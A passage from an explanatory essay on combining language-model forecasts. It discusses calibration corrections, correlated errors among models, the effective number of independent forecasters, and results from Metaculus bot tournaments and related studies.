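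Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each weaker model on its own to separate the effect of correcting forecasts from the effect of combining them. The best corrected model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Combining two models therefore seems to add something, although the best corrected model was also picked using the test questions, and from fewer candidates. The study did not correct the strongest model's own forecasts. A builder with access to that model could recalibrate it too, which would make a harder comparison for the pairs.

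### Learning from how far people agree

Each past question gives a calibrator only one yes-or-no outcome to learn from. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, also use people's forecasts on the same questions. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast, then returns a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each value is as the event's probability. Two numbers, α and β, set the distribution's shape, and its mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast.

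Outcomes alone can't determine the width of the curve. A curve with α = 30 and β = 20 has the same mean, 0.6, as a much wider one with α = 3 and β = 2, so both fit any set of outcomes equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question, so that it learns a narrow curve where people agreed and a wide one where they did not. For Metaculus questions they used the forecasts of individual people. For Polymarket questions they had to use the range of prices over time, which measures how much the market price changed rather than how far people agreed. The calibrator uses human forecasts only in training.

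On 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4's own forecasts scored 0.146. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.129 and the full calibrator to 0.125. A version of the calibrator trained only on outcomes scored 0.128, so human disagreement improved the score by only 0.003, and repeated training runs typically varied by 0.001 to 0.002. The improvement is more credible because three other models had similar gains of 0.001 to 0.003. The width of the curve was more useful as a warning, because it tracked the size of the errors better than the models' stated confidence did.

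Dai and colleagues also trained a calibrator that read only the question, with no forecast from any model. It scored 0.140, better than Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts, evidently because it had learned how often different kinds of events happen. Calibration improved the score of Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, from 0.185 to 0.137, but the calibrator that never saw Qwen's forecasts did almost as well.

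### Which past questions count

The main objection to this view is that calibration holds only relative to a set of questions. Suppose that events with a reading of 0.70 happened 80% of the time across all past questions, but 60% of the time when the question was about a central bank. Then 0.80 and 0.60 are both calibrated probabilities for the rate cut, each relative to its own set, and the outcomes don't determine which set to use. The central bank set seems more relevant but contains fewer cases. A frequency of 60% among 20 past decisions has a standard error of 11 points, compared with about 1 point for a frequency of 80% among 2,000 questions.

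A correction that works on one set can do harm on another. Dai and colleagues took corrections fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| Forecasts | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-32B, Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 |
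| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B, Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.137 | 0.235 |

Platt scaling erased Qwen3-32B's slight advantage over a constant 50% forecast and widened the average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies from 10 to 15 points. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator still helped on Kalshi, probably because it uses the question's text and can adjust forecasts for a sports-like question and an election differently, whereas Platt scaling gives every forecast of 0.70 the same correction.

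The fixed slope of 1.73 has not carried over reliably either. Yuan and colleagues, who include Alur, applied it to GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Shrinking the forecasts instead improved the score by about 1%. Stretching also made the forecasts less consistent with each other. For sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1, the measured violation grew by 28%. The model and questions had changed since the 2024 test. The new test also used single answers, which are noisier than a mean of ten, and stretching magnifies noise.

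Even the direction of the error depends on the system and the questions. Alur and colleagues found that their search-based system hedged too much, while Dai and colleagues found that models asked directly for a probability were overconfident. Topic may matter too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology. Peng and colleagues' results come from favorable conditions, because they divided the questions at random, so each pair had the same mix of topics and dates in fitting and testing.

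### Corrections for each kind of question

Defenders of recalibration can reply that the objection only calls for choosing past questions more carefully. One way is to fit a correction for each kind of question, but rely more on the record across all questions when a kind has few outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this for forecasts that come from outside the language model. It fits a and b once to all past questions and once to each kind, then takes a weighted average of the two versions. The version for a kind gets weight n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past outcomes of that kind, so its weight is one sixth with 10 outcomes and four fifths with 200.

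Murphy tried a related method that gives each source of questions its own intercept. When Kimi K2.5 could also see the human crowd's forecast, the method raised its Brier Index by 0.98 points, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Platt scaling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, Murphy found no overall gain distinguishable from chance, as one would expect if its forecasts were already well calibrated.

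Another remedy is to collect a few outcomes of the new kind. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested this on models' confidence in their answers to questions, rather than on forecasts of events. On a subject the calibrator had never seen, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 points. Refitting on about 100 cases from that subject cut the gap to 5 points, but it did not restore the lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, for the same reason that Platt scaling could not have fixed Douven's plain mean.

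If a builder has no outcomes for a new kind of question, they can give more weight to the past questions that most resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The past questions must cover the kinds that will come up, and the relationship between the pooled forecast and the outcome must be the same for past and new questions. The second condition is the one in dispute, and a builder can't check it without outcomes for the new questions.

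Calibrating the pool against outcomes works where outcomes accumulate quickly, as they do for weekly economic data or sports, and works less well where they accumulate slowly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which fits separate corrections for three types of biological data, notes that the method cannot be used for a new type of experiment with no past results. Interest-rate decisions fall in between. The US Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year, so collecting a hundred outcomes would take more than twelve years, and few pool builders will still be using the same models by then. Adding other central banks' decisions would shorten the wait, but this assumes that the models misjudge all central banks in the same way.

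## The view that the pool is mostly one opinion repeated

The fourth view is that the five rate-cut forecasts are mostly noisy readings of a single shared opinion. That opinion may be a good one, but on this view the models' agreement gives little extra reason to trust it. A builder can recalibrate a pooled forecast of 0.70 without knowing how many separate opinions went into it.

### The effective number of forecasters

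Suppose N forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r across questions. The error of their average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance is therefore the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²) / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would reduce error as much as the correlated group does:

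n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The group counts as N forecasters if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. For values of r in between, the effective number approaches 1/r as N grows but never exceeds it.

| Forecasters | Effective number, r = 0.4 | Effective number, r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 1.30 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 2.50 | 1.30 |

The idea is much older than language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors follow a joint bell curve and found that the upper bounds on what they can provide together tend to be "remarkably low".

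A large correlated pool can also look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 and whose random noise is independent. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Anyone who ran the panel twice would get nearly the same answer both times and could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

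The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated. It also leaves out any constant bias that the models share. Correlation measures how errors vary around their averages, so r doesn't change if every model answers 0.10 too high on every question.

### Three models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured these correlations for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read a question's title and background and gave a single probability, without searching for news. A model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

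The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards "yes", by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The models answered in 2025 and could have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three got right with near certainty. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78.

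Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", with an effective number of about 1.3. The formula gives 1.18 for three models. The 1.3 figure is 1/0.77, the ceiling for an unlimited number of models.

Yet averaging even these three models would have helped. Their plain average would have scored about 0.150, calculated from the Brier scores, leans and correlations that Spiro reports. The models' individual scores averaged 0.175, and the best of them, Claude, scored 0.161. A group that counts as 1.2 forecasters can therefore still beat its best member. The average would have been far behind the Metaculus community's pooled human forecast, which scored 0.084.

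### The same wrong answers

If models share an opinion, they should also share mistakes on questions that have nothing to do with the future. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

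On the first leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed, on average, where random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed on 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some pairs agreed almost every time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

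After allowing for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed more, by about 7 points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared mistakes, compared with 60% for two average models. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy corresponded to only about 5 points more agreement.

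Accuracy could produce some of this agreement without any shared opinion. A model that can rule out two of the three wrong answers can only err by choosing the third, so two capable models can make the same mistake independently. If the answer key contains an error, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the leaderboard will mark them wrong. People also fall for the same tempting options. But these explanations don't account for the extra agreement between models from one developer, which is better evidence that a common origin leads to shared mistakes.

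### Why copies of a model agree

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause in training. Developers usually finish a model by training it on pairs of answers to the same prompt to favor the one that people, or another model, preferred. Begin and colleagues used Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes versions from before and after this step.

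They asked copies of each version to pick the true statement from a pair and measured how often the copies got the same questions right or wrong. Preference training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%.

They also had copies of another 8-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama 3.1, trade in a market with an automatic market maker based on the logarithmic scoring rule. Each copy saw the current price and bought when its stated confidence was higher. Ten copies had an error correlation of 0.70, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right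 between 66% and 70% of the time, with no trend. A majority vote of ten independent forecasters, each right 70% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time if a coin toss broke ties.

This result follows almost directly from how the copies answer, because the correlation between them measures how consistent the model is. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its copies are all right or all wrong, and the correlation is 1 however accurate the model is. Making the model's word choice more random lowers the correlation. Begin and colleagues found that raising Llama's randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell by only 2 points.

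The preference-training result has the same limit. It compares copies of one model, so it shows that training makes a model's repeated answers more alike, not that it makes OpenAI's models more like Anthropic's. Across four model families of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the error correlation was 0.40 between families and 0.68 within a family. At 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues attribute the correlation between families to knowledge that all such models share, but they have no before-and-after test of that.

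These experiments also used small models, and the questions were about fixed facts rather than future events. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where models that learned from the same web pages are especially likely to repeat the same falsehood. The models' confidence was almost always between 0.9 and 1.0, whatever their accuracy.

### Chance that every forecaster shares

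The strongest criticism of the one-opinion view concerns how Spiro measured errors. Even the best forecast of an event is usually between 0 and 1, but the outcome is either 0 or 1. Every forecaster's error includes this difference.

Satopää and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge a forecast, as an estimate of the event's true probability or as an estimate of the outcome itself. Write θ for the true probability, p for a model's forecast and o for the outcome. Then

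p − o = (p − θ) + (θ − o).

The first part is the difference between the model's forecast and the true probability, θ. The second part is the random variation in the outcome, which is the same for every model that answers the question. It averages zero and has variance θ(1 − θ).

Suppose that every model reports the true probability plus its own independent noise, so they share no mistake at all. Let the noise have a variance of 0.0225, which means that a forecast is typically 15 points off. Let the outcome's variance average 0.15, as it would for events with true probabilities of about 18% or 82%. The covariance between two models' errors is then 0.15, because the chance is the only thing they have in common. Each model's error variance is 0.15 + 0.0225 = 0.1725. The correlation is

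0.15 / 0.1725 = 0.87.

That is higher than the 0.77 that Spiro measured, so a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself prove a shared opinion.

In this example, the formula treats three models as equivalent to 1.1 forecasters, which is correct for the Brier score. One model scores 0.1725, the average of three scores 0.1575, and averaging more models cannot lower the score below 0.15. But that 0.15 comes from the unpredictability of the events, so better forecasting could remove only 0.0225 of the single model's score. Averaging three models removes two thirds of that 0.0225, as expected for three independent forecasters.

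Better forecasters therefore look more alike on this measure. If two models reported the true probability on every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, and the formula would count them as one forecaster. On ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101 in October 2025. If the superforecasters' score came entirely from chance in the outcomes, two models that each scored 0.101 would have an error correlation of 0.80 even if their departures from the true probabilities were independent. A rise in error correlation from one generation of models to the next could simply mean that the models had improved.

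Buy and Sell calls on stocks create a similar problem. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, the calls were unanimous Buys 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after a fall. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. But two models that make the same call on the same stock are bound to be right or wrong together, so the correlation adds nothing to the fact that the models nearly always chose Buy.

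That fact is still good evidence of a shared lean, and someone who followed all three models would have been making one bet. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because Zhang left out days on which any of the models issued a Hold. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells in all, and at least 170 of them must have fallen on those days, since too few of the remaining cases lack unanimous Buys to account for them. The correlation therefore leaves out disagreements in which one model issued a Sell and another a Hold.

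Kim and colleagues' leaderboard measure avoids the problem of outcome chance, because a multiple-choice question has a fixed answer and each model can choose among several wrong ones. Their third test is more exposed, because it had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions and counted any difference from a human rating as error. For models of average accuracy from different developers, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If the human rater was unusually harsh on one resume, every model's error on it went up.

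### Departures from a better forecast

One way to remove the effect of chance in the outcome is to measure how far the models' forecasts are from a better forecast instead of from the outcome. The better forecast replaces θ, so this can be done without deciding whether events have true probabilities. However, the better forecast must reflect all the information available to the models.

Spiro's figures allow a rough version of this test. Suppose the Metaculus community's forecast was as good as possible, so that its Brier score of 0.084 came entirely from chance. The three models' errors had variances of about 0.16 after their leans were subtracted. If the models had departed from the community's forecast independently, the correlations between their errors would have averaged about 0.52. The measured average was 0.77, which implies that the departures had a correlation of about 0.5. Three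 models with that correlation are worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. So about two thirds of the measured correlation could come from chance, and the rest comes from something the models share.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.084 figure. The covariance between two models' errors averaged about 0.125. If the best possible forecast from what the models knew would also have scored 0.125, chance would explain the whole correlation, leaving no shared mistake. The right figure is probably higher than 0.084, because the community could follow the news while a question was open and the models could not search. Models that all miss the same news will differ from the community in the same direction. Pooling can't fix that, but a search tool might, so it is a different problem from a shared misjudgment.

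Douven has evidence that missing news isn't the whole explanation. He compared each model with Manifold's prices on the date the model's training data ended. For three OpenAI models with training data up to September 2024, Manifold's prices at that time scored 0.204 on the 208 original questions, while the models scored between 0.328 and 0.347. The traders were much more accurate, even though they couldn't have known any later news than the models.

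Douven's scores also show that averaging closed little of the gap between the models and the market price. His fifteen models had an average Brier score of about 0.342, and the market price from August 2025, when the last model's training data ended, scored 0.132. If the models had departed from the price independently, averaging would have cut the gap of 0.210 to a fifteenth, and the mean would have scored about 0.146. It scored 0.266, as expected from averaging 1.6 independent models. This figure is rough because some of the models had probably seen the answers to older questions, but it is close to the 1.5 from Spiro's data.

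But these departures are not a single opinion. If the fifteen models' forecasts had been one opinion plus noise, the best possible pool would have been some average of them, and changing the weights could have done little to improve its ranking of events. Yet the learned weights in Douven's regression did improve the ranking. When a program searched 50 times for formulas that imitated his neural network, eight models appeared in the results every time. Three of those eight were among the weakest in the study, which suggests that they contributed something the stronger models lacked.

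Contamination is a less encouraging possible explanation for that pattern. If a strong model has already seen the answer and a weak one hasn't, the gap between them is very informative, but it disappears on new questions. The better ranking on 94 clean questions suggests that contamination doesn't account for all of the benefit.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. When Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecast with the market price in busy markets, the AI forecast got about a third of the weight, which would not have happened if it only repeated human opinion. Aitchison and colleagues compared models' forecasts with each other, without using outcomes, and found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 stayed close to Gemini 3 Pro while Grok 4 was further away. Such closeness can come from shared skill as easily as from shared mistakes. It can also come from shared evidence, since Aitchison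 and colleagues gave every model the same research results, and Li and colleagues show in an idealized model that giving forecasters identical evidence makes their errors correlated.

### How alike human forecasters are

Whether 0.77 is high also depends on how correlated people's errors are. Spiro says human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and calls the models' correlation three to five times higher. The 0.1 to 0.3 range comes from a 2014 paper, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the data in that paper are professional economists' forecasts of economic indicators, which are quantities such as growth or inflation rather than yes/no events.

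People answering Spiro's 568 questions could hardly have had correlations that low. Their errors would also include the randomness of the outcomes, which adds at least 0.084 to the covariance between any two people if the community forecast is as good as possible. For a correlation of 0.2, their error variance would have to be 0.084/0.2 = 0.42, which is worse than the mean squared error of 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even a correlation of 0.3 would require an error variance of 0.28, unless people departed from the best forecast in opposite directions.

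A better benchmark comes from the geopolitical tournament that made the superforecasters known. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate three parts of a forecast: a systematic lean, variation that tracks the outcome, and random variation unrelated to the outcome. None of the three includes what no forecaster could yet know. To test the method, they simulated people who resembled the tournament's untrained participants. The simulated people's forecasts varied mostly because of noise, and the signals behind two people's forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.04.

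Converting their settings into forecasts gives an ordinary error correlation of about 0.59 for two such people. Almost all of it comes from chance in the outcomes, because the simulated events happened 21% of the time and the people knew little about which ones would happen. So on yes/no questions, two people who have hardly anything in common can still have an error correlation of 0.6. Spiro's models had a higher correlation, 0.77, but they were also more accurate than these simulated people, and accuracy alone raises the correlation. Measuring the correlation among the people who answered the same 568 questions would settle the comparison.

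People share biases too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues coded the tournament's questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and found that untrained participants overestimated change. By their estimates, someone with no specific information about an event would have given it a probability of about 33% when the right forecast was 19%. This resembles the models' bias towards "yes", and it is the easiest shared mistake to correct, since an intercept fitted to past outcomes lowers every forecast. Subtracting the average bias from the mean of Spiro's three models would improve its score from about 0.150 to 0.138.

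Strong correlations also appear among forecasting programs other than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined to forecast COVID-19. The median model's average absolute error was 13% lower than a simple baseline's, and the combined forecast's was 34% lower. The paper estimates that 28 independent, unbiased models could have reduced the error by 97%. That figure appears to come from dividing the absolute error by 28, but the absolute error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, which would give about 84%. The actual 34% reduction is about what 1.7 independent models would have achieved, though here too every model's error includes surprises in the epidemic that none of them could have foreseen.

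### What shared error does to a forecast's margin

The estimates of 1.5 and 1.6 effective forecasters are rough, but they should change how someone reads the spread of a pool. If each rate-cut model typically departs from the best available forecast by 15 points, and the departures have a correlation of 0.5, then half of the error variance is common to all the models and half is specific to each. The models' answers will typically differ from their shared opinion by about 11 points. A user who treats the five answers as independent will divide 11 by √5 and conclude that the average is accurate to within about 5 points. The typical error is actually about 12 points, because averaging does not reduce the shared half of the variance.

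More models make the illusion worse. With fifty models the apparent margin falls to 1.5 points, while the actual error is still about 11.

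## What happens to the forecast when models are added or swapped

Each view implies a different result when models are added to a pool. If the pool estimates an average of beliefs, the forecast should settle as the pool grows, as a poll does when it reaches more people. It won't necessarily become more accurate, because averaging guarantees an improvement only over the average member, and new models can make the average member worse. If the pool combines evidence, the forecast should keep improving as long as new models bring new facts. If the models repeat one opinion, adding more should stop helping almost immediately.

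The calibration view implies no prediction of this kind, since a formula fitted to outcomes can use any model whose answers are informative about them. But it does imply that replacing a model means fitting the weights again, because the weights that Peng and colleagues fitted are specific to particular pairs of models.

### Every split of five answers

Aitchison and colleagues directly compared rosters drawn from five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. Each model answered 113 yes/no questions three times, all from a Metaculus tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025. A roster had five answers, with no more than three from one model, and the pool was their plain average, kept between 0.05 and 0.95. A pool that gave the actual outcome a probability of p scored 100(1 + log₂ p)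 points, so 50% scored 0 and certainty in the right outcome would score 100.

The best of the 101 possible rosters had two answers from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and looked for the best roster among those remaining. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points a question, and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, which makes the two nearly interchangeable. Grok 4 ranked third when each model forecast alone, but its forecasts were less like those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the other models could not easily replace it.

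These differences are small. A pool gains about 1.7 points by giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.79. Aitchison and colleagues computed no confidence intervals, but the standard error can be roughly estimated. If one pool gives the actual outcome 0.75 and another gives it 0.70, their scores differ by 10 points on that question. If two rosters typically differed by that much, the standard error over 113 questions would be about 0.9 points. Grok 4's contribution would then be just under two standard errors, and the others would be indistinguishable from zero. They also measured the losses from removing members on the same questions they used to choose the winning roster, so removing a member could never appear to help.

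Four researchers at Mantic, a London company, conclude that the best roster never takes all its answers from one model. But they allowed at most three answers per model, which guarantees this result for rosters of five. Their separate test of weighted averages is better evidence, because it allowed one model to have all the weight. The best weights were about 0.56 for the specially trained model, 0.26 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.18 for GPT-5. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. A finding that favors specially trained models suits Mantic, whose own bot competes in Metaculus tournaments.

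### Ten bots and 274 bots

Metaculus has tested much larger pools in its tournaments. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a pool of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below a pool of ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A pool of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

On a yes/no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot pool's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional pool's. If the professionals gave that outcome 0.70, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 0.698, and a score of −12.08 means they gave it 0.62. So the choice of bots alone moves a typical forecast by about 8 percentage points.

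*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) explains how Metaculus picked and pooled the teams in the spring tournament. The professionals answered 100 of the 327 questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other 227 as the bot team, so no bot could join the team through luck on the questions that counted. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

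In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The official team of ten scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at about fifty.

The flat stretch between two and ten bots fits the view that the models make much the same forecasts. Among independent bot makers who answered a survey, the ten highest-placed all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in the final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. Ten such bots are closer to one or two models with ten sets of prompts and search tools than to ten different models. One bot on the team included Grok because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with the others, a strategy Aitchison and colleagues recommend.

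The averaging view explains why the pool then got worse. Each new bot ranked below those already on the team and pulled the median toward the opinion of a weaker population. Neither shared opinion nor separate evidence explains the decline. The full spring roster was also an unusual population, because more than a third of its 173 bots were Metaculus's own test bots, which ran the same prompt on different models.

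The team of ten has improved a great deal since 2024:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.63 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.64 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.59 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 0.57 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.69 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.70 |

The bots showed no clear progress over the first four seasons and then nearly closed the gap. The small gain from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.784). Metaculus chooses a new top ten every season, and bot makers can replace the models inside their bots at any time, so the table shows the effect of swapping rather than the progress of a fixed roster. Replacing the ten best bots of mid-2025 with the ten best of spring 2026 gained about 19 points, whereas going from ten bots to 274 in summer 2026 lost about 12. The 19 points are only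 approximate because the questions also changed between seasons and, at the start of 2025, Metaculus simplified how it chooses the team.

### Thirty answers to the same question

The outcome of an event is partly chance, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' error is a shared mistake. Estimating a fixed quantity, such as how much gasoline a car burns in its lifetime, avoids that problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 529 questions of this kind to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in teams of up to thirty copies. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high is off by 1. A single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12–34% of questions, depending on the model.

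Averaging a model's answers to a question does not remove the error they all share. For the typical model, this shared error made up 91% of the variance, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of thirty copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had scattered independently around the truth on each question.

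Letting copies of a model read each other's answers did not help much. After three rounds, their disagreement had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was practically unchanged. Every model also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so pooling different models does not remove this bias.

Fortuna and Bertalanič formed a team from the five models closest to each other in accuracy, using one copy of each. The team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for five teams that each used copies of only one of those models, but it was not reliably better than the team of copies of the best of the five. None of the 4,928 mixtures they scored, drawn from 15 models, significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among five-model mixtures, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the members' average error and only −0.10 with how alike their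 errors were.

That seems to contradict Aitchison and colleagues, who found that variety determined which model was hardest to replace. The results probably differ because the sets of models did. The five models in their study scored within a few points of each other, so mixing them could not reduce accuracy much. The 15 small models differed so much in skill that adding a different one usually meant adding a worse one.

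These results may not carry over to the strongest systems, because the models were small, had extended reasoning switched off and could not search. But the gain from repetition was also small in Alur and colleagues' search-based forecaster. Averaging ten answers lowered its Brier score by about 4%, though part of that score comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no pool could remove.

### Randomness, prompts, models and sources

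A builder can make the answers in a pool differ by raising the model's randomness setting, changing the prompt, using different models or giving the models different evidence. Raising the randomness is the easiest of these but helps the least. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, raising the setting from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models more than quadrupled the spread of their answers, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most, because the extra spread is noise that averaging removes.

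*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with pictures. Three older models estimated the weights of people and objects from photographs, at five randomness settings with 15 answers at each. Using several settings was not significantly better than taking one answer from each model with the randomness turned off. The paper recommends the median of several models' answers, which beat 68% of individual answers on average. But the median of three answers is always at least as close to the truth as one of the other two, so at most one of the three can beat it. In the paper's test with product prices, where each model answered once, this alone guarantees about 67%. The better argument for the median is that no single model was the most accurate on every task, so it gives a reasonable answer to a user who can't tell in advance which model to trust.

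The evidence for varied prompts is weak. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team a different template for breaking the problem into parts, which cut the error by 4.6%, but the p-value was 0.089 after correcting for the six prompt changes they tested. In the blog post *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) compared five agents with different roles and information against five identical ones on 4,130 forecasts. The varied team had the better Brier score, 0.0225 against 0.0275, and won on 9 of 14 nights, a result that chance would match or beat about one time in five. Jozefiak did not count this as a win because a constant forecast did as well as either team.

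Pooling answers from different models can reduce error more than pooling repeated answers from one model, but the benefit varies by task. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight estimates. They compared the average of thirty answers from one model with the average of a mixed pool of ten answers from each. The mixed pool had the lowest error on three of the eight tasks. Its average error across all eight, calculated from their figures, was 22%, against 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. Most of that lead comes from one question about the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. Without it, Gemini had the lowest average error, at 12%, compared with 15% for the mixed pool.

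The subway question shows how far the roster can move a pooled number. The reference answer is $450 billion. The margin in the table is the standard error that someone would calculate by treating the thirty answers as independent:

| Thirty answers from | Average estimate | Apparent margin | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1,018 billion | $150 billion | $568 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2,260 billion | $875 billion | $1,810 billion |
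| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $267 billion | $17 billion | $183 billion |
| All three, ten each | $775 billion | $119 billion | $325 billion |

Claude's answers were so consistent that their average looked accurate to within $17 billion, but the average was off by eleven times that amount. The mixed pool was closer than GPT-5 or Gemini because Claude's answers were too low and offset theirs, which were too high. Without Claude, the pool would have lost that benefit.

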